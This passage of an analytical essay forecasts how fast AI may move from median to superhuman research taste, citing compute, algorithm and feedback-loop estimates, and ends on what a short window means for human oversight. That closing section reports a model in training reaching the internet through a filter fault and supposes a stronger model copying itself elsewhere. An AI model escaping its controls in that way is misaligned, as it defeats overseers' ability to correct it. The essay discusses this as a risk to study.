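This also limits how much a low price helps. Say an expert charges $100 for a task, an AI attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt costs $25. A success takes two attempts on average, so it costs $52. Making the AI free would reduce that only to $50, while raising its success rate to 90% would reduce it to about $29.

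### Whether "human-level AI" is a useful idea

Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, argues that no one-dimensional scale can coherently compare AI and people. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but when Expertium asked it for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. No imaginable upbringing would produce a person with that mix of strengths and weaknesses.

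Readers of Expertium's post soon reported that OpenAI's o3 had managed the 269-word task. Another reader compared the task to speaking exactly 269 words without counting, which few people could do. Expertium answered that the point was that AI could be as good as an expert at one thing and useless at something closely related, and that the task itself didn't matter.

There is good statistical evidence that models, at least, fit on one scale. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark put the models in the same order. Even benchmarks from different fields had a median correlation of 0.68. Some of this agreement is trivial because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half the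 variation in scores, and much of the rest may reflect differences between skills.

These correlations compare models with each other, not with people, so a single scale can rank models correctly without showing at which skills they surpass the best humans. In the worked example, each new model from year 5 onwards is better than the last at all four skills, so the rank correlations are 1. Yet in year 6, AI is still within the human range on one skill and at least twice the best human's level on the other three.

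A scale can rank models correctly without the distances between them being meaningful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI's progress looks roughly like a straight line on Epoch AI's index and like exponential growth in time horizons. It argues that these are essentially the same progress plotted on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. If so, "halfway across the human range" has no definite meaning for AI in general, though it can have one for a particular game or test.

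A better defence of the single scale is that the unevenness may not last long. One of Expertium's readers agreed that AI's abilities were uneven, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On a graph covering many decades, the order in which AI passed humans at different skills would hardly be visible. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* adds that some gaps may never close and still not matter. Chimps may be smarter than people in a few ways, but they survive because humans let them.

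Whether the passage takes less than five years depends partly on what "almost everything" includes. AI had overtaken the best human chess players by 2006, but two decades later it was still worse than professionals at judging research proposals. A few early successes don't refute the reader's forecast, but it might be refuted if robots remain far behind at household work. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* questions the common assumption that AI will become less jagged. People who forecast "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does, assume that the gaps will close. Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay jagged, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

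A single scale is misleading for anyone making plans during those years, even if the forecast is right. Five years is a long time for an employer or a government, and what AI can do in the meantime will depend on which skills it has acquired first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) therefore recommends a profile that compares AI with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. An AI could be above the human median, or in the top 1%, on all ten.

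Both standards are harder to meet than they sound, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. They are related, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fail. An AI that passed would be more consistently capable than a typical human, so calling it "human-level" would be slightly odd.

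Todd nevertheless thinks the human level is a natural place to draw a line. An AI with narrower abilities than ours is a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. These views are compatible if human-level AI would still take years to spread through the economy.

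Todd advises naming a more precise ability wherever possible, such as automating coding, AI research or most remote work. Todd includes AI research partly because AI might be able to automate it before most other jobs.

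## How fast progress moves AI through the human range

Research taste is probably human researchers' clearest remaining advantage over AI. No one has yet seen AI cross the human range in research taste, so forecasters estimate the crossing time from how widely taste varies among human researchers and how fast AI moves through that range. That speed depends on how quickly effective compute grows and how far each increase moves AI through the range. The estimates below assume a constant pace of progress, ignoring any acceleration from AI doing the research.

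### What a tenfold increase buys

Ryan Greenblatt guesses in a Redwood Research post that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. An AI at the median would move to roughly the 88th percentile after one increase and the 99th after two. Greenblatt expects the same increase to also provide three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. These gains come together because some new methods make models cheaper or faster without making them more capable. A company that ignored cost and speed might gain only slightly more ability from each tenfold increase, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations.

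The most direct evidence comes from exams that both people and models have taken. Greenblatt converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations and compared them:

| Exam | GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 |
| SAT (college entrance) | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
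| AP calculus | 1.9 |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which implies a gain of about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

The results for OpenAI's reasoning models are similar. On programming contests and the AIME mathematics competition, o1 scored about one standard deviation higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored about one standard deviation higher than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. The extra compute went into reinforcement learning, which suits problems with checkable answers but may do less to improve an AI's judgement about which experiment to run.

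Two other comparisons suggest much larger gains, and Greenblatt's guess is slightly higher because of them. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to slightly above the best. That is a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt discounts this figure because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast and Go programs in general moved through the human range more slowly.

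The other comparison is with human brains. A brain 12% larger than average is one standard deviation above average in size and tends to go with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Making a brain ten times larger would take about 20 of these 12% steps, which suggests a gain of 6 standard deviations in IQ. Developers usually split extra training compute between a larger model and more data, and allowing for this lowers the gain to 3. Both figures deserve little weight, because they extrapolate a weak correlation among ordinary people to a brain ten times the normal size.

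Greenblatt describes the result as a bit above 1 "with huge error bars". The conversion is also meant for AI that can already do all of AI research, and Greenblatt thinks the gains at today's level are probably substantially smaller. While AI is passing through the human range, the actual rate therefore seems more likely to be half the stated rate than double it.

### Measuring research taste

The AI Futures Project reached a similar rate in another way. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, describes the method in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. The project surveyed people about how much better the best researcher at an AI company is than the median one. It then looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures in other fields, and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar speed. This is a big assumption, and Lifland says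 hardly anyone has publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves.

In the project's model, the "median to top" multiplier has a central figure of 3.7, which means that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value as the median researcher from experiments using the same computing power. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.53.

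The "research taste slope" is the number of standard deviations by which AI's research taste improves for a given growth in effective compute. With the project's central settings, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes each experiment about 1.77 times as valuable. One standard deviation of taste multiplies that value by 1.53, so the slope is about 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. The two estimates may not be fully independent, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's post before publication.

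Lifland later raised the slope by about a tenth and the multiplier to 4, after seeing unpublished results from a new test of research taste. Only the slope affects the crossing time. A higher multiplier means that AI becomes more useful as it crosses the range.

### A crossing of about 19 months

The 99.9th percentile of researchers is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, AI needs about 2.6 tenfold increases to cover that distance. In the AI Futures Project's model, GPT-5 is four tenfold increases above GPT-4. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so each increase took about 7¼ months, and 2.6 of them would take about 19 months.

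Greenblatt assumed slower growth in effective compute, about 15-fold a year, which makes each tenfold increase take about 10 months. The table gives the crossing time at both speeds and with different conversion rates:

| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Crossing time at the GPT-4 to GPT-5 pace | Crossing time at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (half Greenblatt's rate) | 5.2 | 37 months | 53 months |
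| 1.2 (Greenblatt's rate) | 2.6 | 19 months | 26 months |
| 1.35 (implied by the project's settings) | 2.3 | 17 months | 23 months |
| 2.4 (double Greenblatt's rate) | 1.3 | 9 months | 13 months |

A rate for a whole profession seems to work about as well for the staff of one AI company, even though they are much better than the typical member of their profession. Greenblatt suggests that in a field of 2 million people, the median employee at a leading AI company might be 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median, and the best few researchers 4.5 above it. The gap between them is 3 standard deviations, almost the same as the 3.1 used here.

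Some tests let us measure the speed directly, without using effective compute. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with expert virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) outscored 61% of the experts and o3 (April 2025) outscored 94%, a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations in 14 months. At this speed, 3.1 standard deviations would take 34 months, close to the 37 months we get by halving Greenblatt's rate.

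Time horizons suggest a faster crossing. Someone in the discussion of Greenblatt's post offered a wild guess that each doubling of the time horizon is worth 0.7 standard deviations among software engineers. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR found for the period since 2023, that guess implies a crossing of 19 months. I trust the virology figure more because it comes from comparisons with experts, though virology questions may be no better a guide to research taste than coding is.

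All of these times start from the median researcher at an AI company, who is far from weak. Starting 2 standard deviations lower would add 12 months at the central rate.

The window also lasts well beyond the top of the human range. The AI Futures Project defines a milestone called the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. An AI that started at the median would have to improve three times as much to reach this milestone as to match the best researcher, which would take 56 months instead of 19. If AI counts as clearly superhuman at this milestone, two thirds of the window comes after AI has matched the best people.

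### Computing power and better algorithms

The pace of a tenfold increase every 7¼ months combines growth in training computation with better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, or about 76 times over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For the combined increase to reach 10,000-fold, training computation would have had to grow about 130-fold in the same period, or 7.5-fold a year.

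Computing power has probably grown more slowly than that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much computing power OpenAI used for research and development from 2018 to 2025, including training and experiments. The total grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models. Time horizons have doubled about every seven months over the long run. If OpenAI's computing power did too, it grew about 3.3-fold a year.

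This and sixfold yearly gains from algorithms make effective compute grow about 20-fold a year, so the crossing takes two years instead of 19 months. A 19-month crossing would require algorithms to improve about 14-fold a year. Some estimates are that high, and they depend a lot on which models people compare.

The estimate of OpenAI's computing power also relies on guesses about which chips the company used, how fully it used them and what they cost. If computing power grew more slowly than estimated, better algorithms must account for more of the models' improvement.

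Even if algorithms explain most of the improvement, AI progress might slow if computing power stopped growing, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models this dependence as very strong, with the growth rate of time horizons proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Lifland told AXRP that he expects both computing power and the number of human researchers to grow much more slowly in the 2030s. If effective compute then grew half as fast (in orders of magnitude a year), the 19-month crossing would take a little over three years.

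The pace of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be too low an estimate for the models of late 2026, since part of that period came before the speed-up in April 2024. It is less clear that progress in research taste sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for a change of pace in four measures, including METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. Programming and mathematics have many problems with checkable answers, so developers can train models on them directly. They can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was right.

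### Why chess took so much longer

Two differences account for most of the gap between 19 months and the 49 years AI took in chess. One is the starting point. The 49 years began with a program that played like a beginner, and AI needed about 33 years to reach professional level. The remaining 650 points, from a professional's rating of 2200 to Kasparov's 2851, took about 15 years at the average speed.

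The other difference is how fast the inputs grew. Chess programs' computing power rose by 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. If better software contributed as much as computing power did, effective compute rose tenfold about every three and a half years. At the GPT-4 to GPT-5 pace, it rises tenfold every 7¼ months, about six times as fast. At six times the speed, the last 15 years of chess programs' passage through the human range would have taken two and a half years.

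Greenblatt's conversion gives the same answer for a comparable distance. The best person in a field of 2 million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the median, which takes 4.1 tenfold increases in effective compute, or 30 months. The close match is partly luck, since nobody knows exactly how much software contributed in chess, and a rating of 2200 isn't the median of a field of 2 million. But it suggests that the short estimates for research follow mostly from how fast AI companies now increase effective compute, and don't require research to be easier for AI than chess.

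### What could make the estimate wrong

To place an AI within the human range of research ability, the AI Futures Project first asks what percentage of researchers the AI would beat, then converts that percentage to standard deviations on a bell curve. This works even if human research ability doesn't follow a bell curve.

A more serious problem is that a tenfold increase might not move AI by the same number of standard deviations at every level. *General capability* warns that the relation between a test score and the ability we care about could be distorted in almost any way. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 1.8 standard deviations in the lower half of the distance from the median to the top, but only 0.6 in the upper half. AI would cross the lower half in 6 months and the upper half in 19. A forecaster who assumed the speed in the lower half would continue would predict that AI would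 reach the top more than a year before it actually did.

AI may take longer to cross the top of the human range than a steady gain in standard deviations would imply, as Greenblatt thinks past crossings there fit rank better. In a field of 2 million people, an AI that gains 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase takes 11 months to go from the top 0.1% to the level of the single best person. If each tenfold increase instead improves its rank 20-fold, passing those last 2,000 people takes 18 months.

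Extrapolating from rank probably underestimates progress beyond the best humans. For example, Greenblatt thinks the best Go program that developers could now train with 10²⁵ operations would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Yet it might have only 10³ to 10⁸ times the effective compute of the first program to beat the best human. If each tenfold increase in effective compute improved rank 20-fold, a program with 10³ times the compute would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths.

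Each tenfold increase in effective compute could also improve AI by more once it passes the human range. Greenblatt expects the gains to move closer to the large ones suggested by human brains once AI is far above people. The distance from the best researcher to the Superintelligent AI Researcher is 6.2 standard deviations, which takes 37 months at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase but 15 months at 3. Nobody can check either rate against human scores, because no human scores that high.

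Even if AI's ability kept rising steadily, its usefulness might not. Greenblatt notes that in some fields, being 6 standard deviations better than the best person may not make much practical difference. In AI research, the best people seem to be so much more productive than the median that the benefits of greater ability probably don't stop right at the top of the human range. An AI Futures Project survey with 12 responses supports this, since it found that a standard deviation of research taste was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. Lifland warns against putting much weight on so few answers.

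Finally, research taste may not closely follow AI's other skills. When models had to choose the better of two safety research proposals, nearly every leading model released between October 2025 and the summer of 2026 scored within the range that guessing could produce. At the central rate, AI should have gained more than one standard deviation over that time. The test could have missed such a gain, because it has so few questions that it barely distinguishes between models near the bottom. In the unpublished results that led Lifland to raise the slope, however, Claude Opus 5 roughly matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. AI is either already some way through the 19 months or has yet to begin them, depending on which test is the better guide.

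## How AI-driven research could shorten the window

At a constant pace of progress, AI would need about 19 months to go from the research taste of the median researcher to that of the best, and 56 months to go far beyond the best. The pace may increase, because better AI can do more of the research that produces the next AI, which then arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. If this feedback loop is strong, AI will get through that part of the window in much less than 56 months.

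New ideas get harder to find, which slows this feedback loop. Researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more research than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's help with research grows faster than the amount of research each new gain requires.

### How long each doubling takes

The AI Futures Project describes this balance with a single number, b. Each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take this many months:

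| Doubling | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Third | 2.9 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Fifth | 1.4 | 6 | 12.4 |
| Total | 17 | 30 | 45 |

Five doublings make research 32 times as fast in every column, but they take 17 months when b is 0.7 and 45 months when b is 1.2. With b at 0.7, any number of further doublings would take less than four more months in total. In practice something would stop them, such as a limit to how efficient software can be. With b above 1, research still gets much faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

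AI also has to improve by roughly five doublings in research taste. In the project's December 2025 model, the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. The Superintelligent AI Researcher is three times as far above the median, so it gets about 51 times as much (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7), which is between five and six doublings.

The project calculates b from two estimates. The first is how much AI's research taste improves as its software becomes more efficient. With the December settings, a 16-fold gain in efficiency improves taste enough to double the speed of research. The second is how much research such a gain takes, which the project infers from past progress. A 16-fold gain requires the total amount of research done so far to grow about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of speed therefore takes 2.4 times as much research as the previous one, but the company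 does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.2 times as long.

The project's estimate of 1.2 for b is very uncertain. In its simulations, b was below 1 in 38% of cases and below 0.7 in 17%. The model behind AI 2027, which the project had published eight months earlier, used about 0.7. Most of the increase from 0.7 came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

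Economists often express the same balance as r, the number of times research speed doubles when the total amount of research doubles once. The loop runs away if r is above 1. The December settings imply an r of about 0.79, so the loop would have to be about 1.3 times as strong to run away. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast software improved in several fields with how many more researchers it took to keep up that pace, and finds evidence that the loop could run away.

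### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The first of the AI Futures Model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began basing its estimate of when this will happen partly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, guessed that the uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every 5 months. He estimated that the uplift would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. At that rate, the part above 1 would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings.

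Until then the project had relied on METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one poorly known setting in the project's model could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The project now also uses coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same forecasters chose the settings for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

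AI speeds up research during the first stage too, but the project now thinks this matters less than it thought in 2025. In the AI 2027 model, if AI made software research twice as fast, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though new ideas get harder to find. As an extreme example, Lifland told AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve very little if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could be.

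The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the company's best person. Its length depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic and how fast that taste then improves. Adding coding labour helps less and less, and Lifland recalled that in the model even an unlimited amount would make software research only about 15 times as fast, because the company's computing power for experiments would still be fixed. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the project expects it to drive any very fast takeoff.

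In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. It becomes a Superintelligent AI Researcher, then matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally reaches superintelligence, though the order of these milestones can vary. The project counts an AI as matching top experts if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation, with the resources of a large technology company. In some simulations, AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, self-improvement stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company obtains more computing power.

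In Kokotajlo's version of the model, AI reaches the research taste of the median company researcher around the time the Automated Coder arrives. The second and third stages therefore cover at least the progress that would take 56 months at a constant pace.

### Lifland's forecast and its revisions

In December 2025 Lifland gave these chances for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence:

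| Time | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Within 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the model's figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and with the rest of the economy. That help takes longer to have an effect than better software does, so Lifland raised the three-year figure more than the one-year figure. Lifland also thought that companies with a huge supply of AI labour would turn to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

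On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave a median estimate of 2 years for the whole passage. That is less than half the 56 months that a shorter distance would take at a constant pace. But Lifland also gave a 20% chance that the whole passage would take 10 years or more.

Subtracting one median date from another in forecasts like these can overstate the median time between milestones. Lifland's median was about 2032 for the Automated Coder and about 2035 for AI that matches top experts, yet the median time between them was only about 1.25 years. The dates are further apart because the arrival of the first milestone and the wait for the second both have a long tail of slow outcomes, which makes the second milestone's median date later than the sum of the two medians.

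The August 2026 revision added the time it takes to retrain a model. A better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company has trained a model with it. Suppose b is 0.7 and each doubling of research speed needs a new training run of at least three months. The first five doublings then take 19 months instead of 17, but the first ten take 34 months instead of 19. Retraining mostly slows the fastest part of a runaway loop, so the AI Futures Project reported a somewhat slower passage and a lower chance of a very fast one.

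But the same revision also made research taste improve faster, which lowers b. If nothing else in the calculation changed, Lifland's new settings reduce b from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo's settings for taste imply about 0.9, so the loop would run away. The two forecasters therefore disagree about whether b is above or below 1, though the gap between their estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

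The expected dates also moved earlier during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project shortened its forecasts again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi disagrees with the project in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which implies that the project puts it at 50% or more. All the project's forecasts since August assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

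In the model, an earlier start tends to come with a shorter passage, although it doesn't guarantee one. Among the December simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had b below the AI 2027 value, compared with 17% of all simulations. If AI's skills improve quickly before the milestone, they probably improve quickly after it too. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because if the Automated Coder came late, companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then, which might make the passage extremely fast.

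### Davidson's forecasts and an older survey

Davidson's 2023 forecast starts much earlier in AI's development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises it as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. One of Davidson's calculations gave 5 years, rather than three, for the step from 20% of jobs to all of them.

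In the report, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave less attention to that final year. He thought the more important disagreement was about how long AI would take to go from having a huge impact to matching people at everything.

Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in about 2040, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated inputs, the model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

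In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts on how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The median expert gave a 10% chance that it would take at most 2 years and a 75% chance that it would take at most 30. The survey predates large language models, so it is useful mainly as history.

These forecasts cover different stretches:

| Forecast | AI at the start | AI at the end | Time |
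|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first part | Can do 20% of jobs by value | Can do all of them | About 3 years |
| Davidson, second part | Can do all jobs | Significantly superhuman | Under 1 year |
| Expert survey | Does most jobs as well as a typical person | Greatly surpasses everyone at most jobs | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Can replace a company's programmers | Far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

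Lifland's forecast, with a median of 2 years, starts from a later point than Davidson's, which totals up to 4. An AI that can replace every programmer at a leading AI company is probably well past the 20% mark, though it may still be worse than people at many other jobs. Davidson's real disagreement is with the surveyed experts, since the second part of his forecast and the survey start at roughly the same point. Davidson expected AI to become superhuman less than a year after that point, while the median expert thought this very unlikely even within two.

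Davidson's later model with Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starts after AI has taken over AI research. It estimates how much and how quickly better software could improve AI if the company's computing power stayed fixed, and it has no set endpoint relative to human ability. It therefore covers roughly the third stage of the AI Futures Model.

The two models also measure progress differently. Davidson and Houlden start from how much less computation AI needs for the same performance, adjust this upwards for gains in ability, and convert the result into extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, is a more natural measure. If AI became much better at this, Davidson and Houlden would have to decide how many extra ordinary researchers the improvement was worth. But researchers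 have measured software efficiency for years and have barely begun to test AI's research taste.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop will run away. In a September 2026 essay, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. For example, each improvement in AI might speed up research enough to produce another a tenth to a fifth as large, which would produce a third, smaller again, and so on. The loop would then add only 11% to 25% in total to the progress people would have made anyway. It would sustain itself only if each improvement produced another at least as large.

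Naam cites evidence that AI still needs a great deal of help. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. At that rate, AI would complete a project of 20 such tasks in a row about 5% of the time if nobody corrected its failures. According to Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

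The AI Futures Project's estimate that the loop needs to be only 1.3 times stronger seems hard to reconcile with Naam's. They probably differ partly because Naam's evidence concerns AI that still depends on people, while the project's figure applies after AI has replaced them. Suppose AI does its share of the research 20 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, the research as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast. At 90% it goes 6.9 times as fast, and at 100% it goes 20 times as fast. A loop that looks weak today could therefore become much stronger when AI takes over the last tenth of the work.

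This reply works only if AI takes over the last tenth, which may include choosing what to study. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that to happen soon. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research is much like mathematics, where persistence and an enormous capacity for work uncover many easy gains. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Naam also expects AI to far exceed people wherever a computer can check the answer, but doubts that this will carry over to everything else. The shadow evaluations support his doubt, since agents that could run hundreds of experiments still chose badly among their own ideas.

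Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's November report is strong evidence that it was. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) notes that the finding applies to well-specified tasks.

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, we can't tell from one doubling in speed whether the loop will run away. To estimate b, we would need to know how long the next doubling takes compared with the first. Two or three measurements wouldn't settle the question either, because b could change as ideas get harder to find.

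The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related objection. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each further unit has taken more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Those who expect an explosion usually accept this, but think a rapidly growing AI workforce could make up for it. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* cites trends that could let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. No human research field has grown nearly that fast, so the difficulty of finding ideas would have to rise much faster than it has in the past to cancel the gain. But these workers would also need computers to test their ideas.

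### Computing power and data

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says the two main things that might block the loop of AI speeding up AI research are a shortage of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* considers it very unlikely that AI will make progress 100 times as fast within a few years, counting the time experiments take. It also sees no sign that language models are on the path that took AlphaGo far beyond human players.

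The AI Futures Project's main answer to limited computing power is better research taste. Suppose 5 of the 100 experiments a company can run each month lead to a useful improvement. If better taste raises that to 25, the company gets five times as much progress from the same chips. With good enough taste, it could also do more research that needs a lot of thought and few experiments. The project's model also doesn't hold computing power fixed, which is why AI often reaches superintelligence within a few years even in simulations where b is above 1.

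These are reasonable replies, but taste can't make up for a shortage of experiments indefinitely. Once every experiment gives a useful result, choosing better experiments could make the results more valuable but couldn't produce more of them. Researchers also acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out. If AI learns it the same way, a shortage of experiments could slow that learning too.

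Training data could be scarce too. AI can invent mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers a computer can check, and train on those. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that such data has worked fairly well for mathematics and coding. Where answers are hard to check, AI may have to learn from people or from slow experience in the real world, unless researchers find a way for it to learn from far fewer examples.

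Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that limited training data makes it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it. If so, AI could match the best researchers when the models predict, but take longer than they predict to become clearly superhuman. The AI Futures Model assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would probably delay the Automated Coder a little, and he made some allowance for this in his overall forecast.

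### Steps that cannot be hurried

Some steps take time even with unlimited computers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*. It can range from seconds for rewriting the software around a finished model, to months for improving the main stage of training, to decades for developing a new generation of chipmaking machines. Each quick loop improves only a small part of the system, so Ord expects its gains to run out soon if nothing else changes.

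Many mathematical models treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. In such a model, b below 1 leads to infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Ord shows that this can't happen if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some fixed time, however large the gain. A company whose training runs last a month can make at most 12 trips in a year, and 12 finite gains add up to a finite gain.

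Ord's result rules out infinite progress, which hardly anyone expects, but not very fast progress. If each generation of AI took a month and doubled AI's research ability, that ability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI took over steps from people, then settle at a fast but steady rate once generations couldn't get any shorter, and eventually slow as it neared some limit.

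Forecasters have begun to build these delays into their models. The largest omission the AI Futures Project corrected in August was retraining. One of its forecasters noted that, since the project had overlooked retraining until recently, it might have missed other slow steps too. That forecaster now gives a 25% chance that such steps prevent AI from going from the Automated Coder to the level of top experts in less than six months. The same forecaster also caps many of the slowest simulations at ten, five or two years, to allow for AI speeding up chip production.

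AI might shorten the slow steps themselves, for example by finding faster training methods. Eth and Davidson considered this possibility, but Ord expects that training time would eventually reach a minimum.

Even with a minimum of a few weeks, the window could still be very short. Ord points out that if AI made research steadily ten times as fast, each year would produce a decade of ordinary progress, even without a runaway loop. At that speed, the 56-month passage would take less than six months.

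## What the window's length means for oversight

A six-month passage would give people very little time to react if something went wrong. *Oversight* means people's ability to check what AI systems do, notice faults and correct them in time. It is easiest while AI is within the human range, because a specialist can read the AI's code or follow its argument and judge whether it is right. Once AI is clearly superhuman, the specialist is like a club player who watches two chess programs play and can see the moves but can't tell which are mistakes.

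People are also more likely to recover from a failure during the window. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) describes a September 2026 failure in which a model that OpenAI was still training connected to the internet because of a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later. A far more capable model might have used the same connection to copy itself elsewhere, which repairing the filters wouldn't have undone.

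### How many corrections fit

Engineers know how to repair a network filter. A flaw in what a model is trying to achieve could take much longer to deal with. Suppose people need 5 months to notice such a flaw, 5 months to find a remedy and 2 months to apply it. Each round of correction then takes 12 months, so a 10-year window allows ten rounds, an 18-month window one, and a 6-month window none. Faster responses allow more:

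| Window | 12 months per round | 6 months per round | 3 months per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 18 months | 1 | 3 | 6 |
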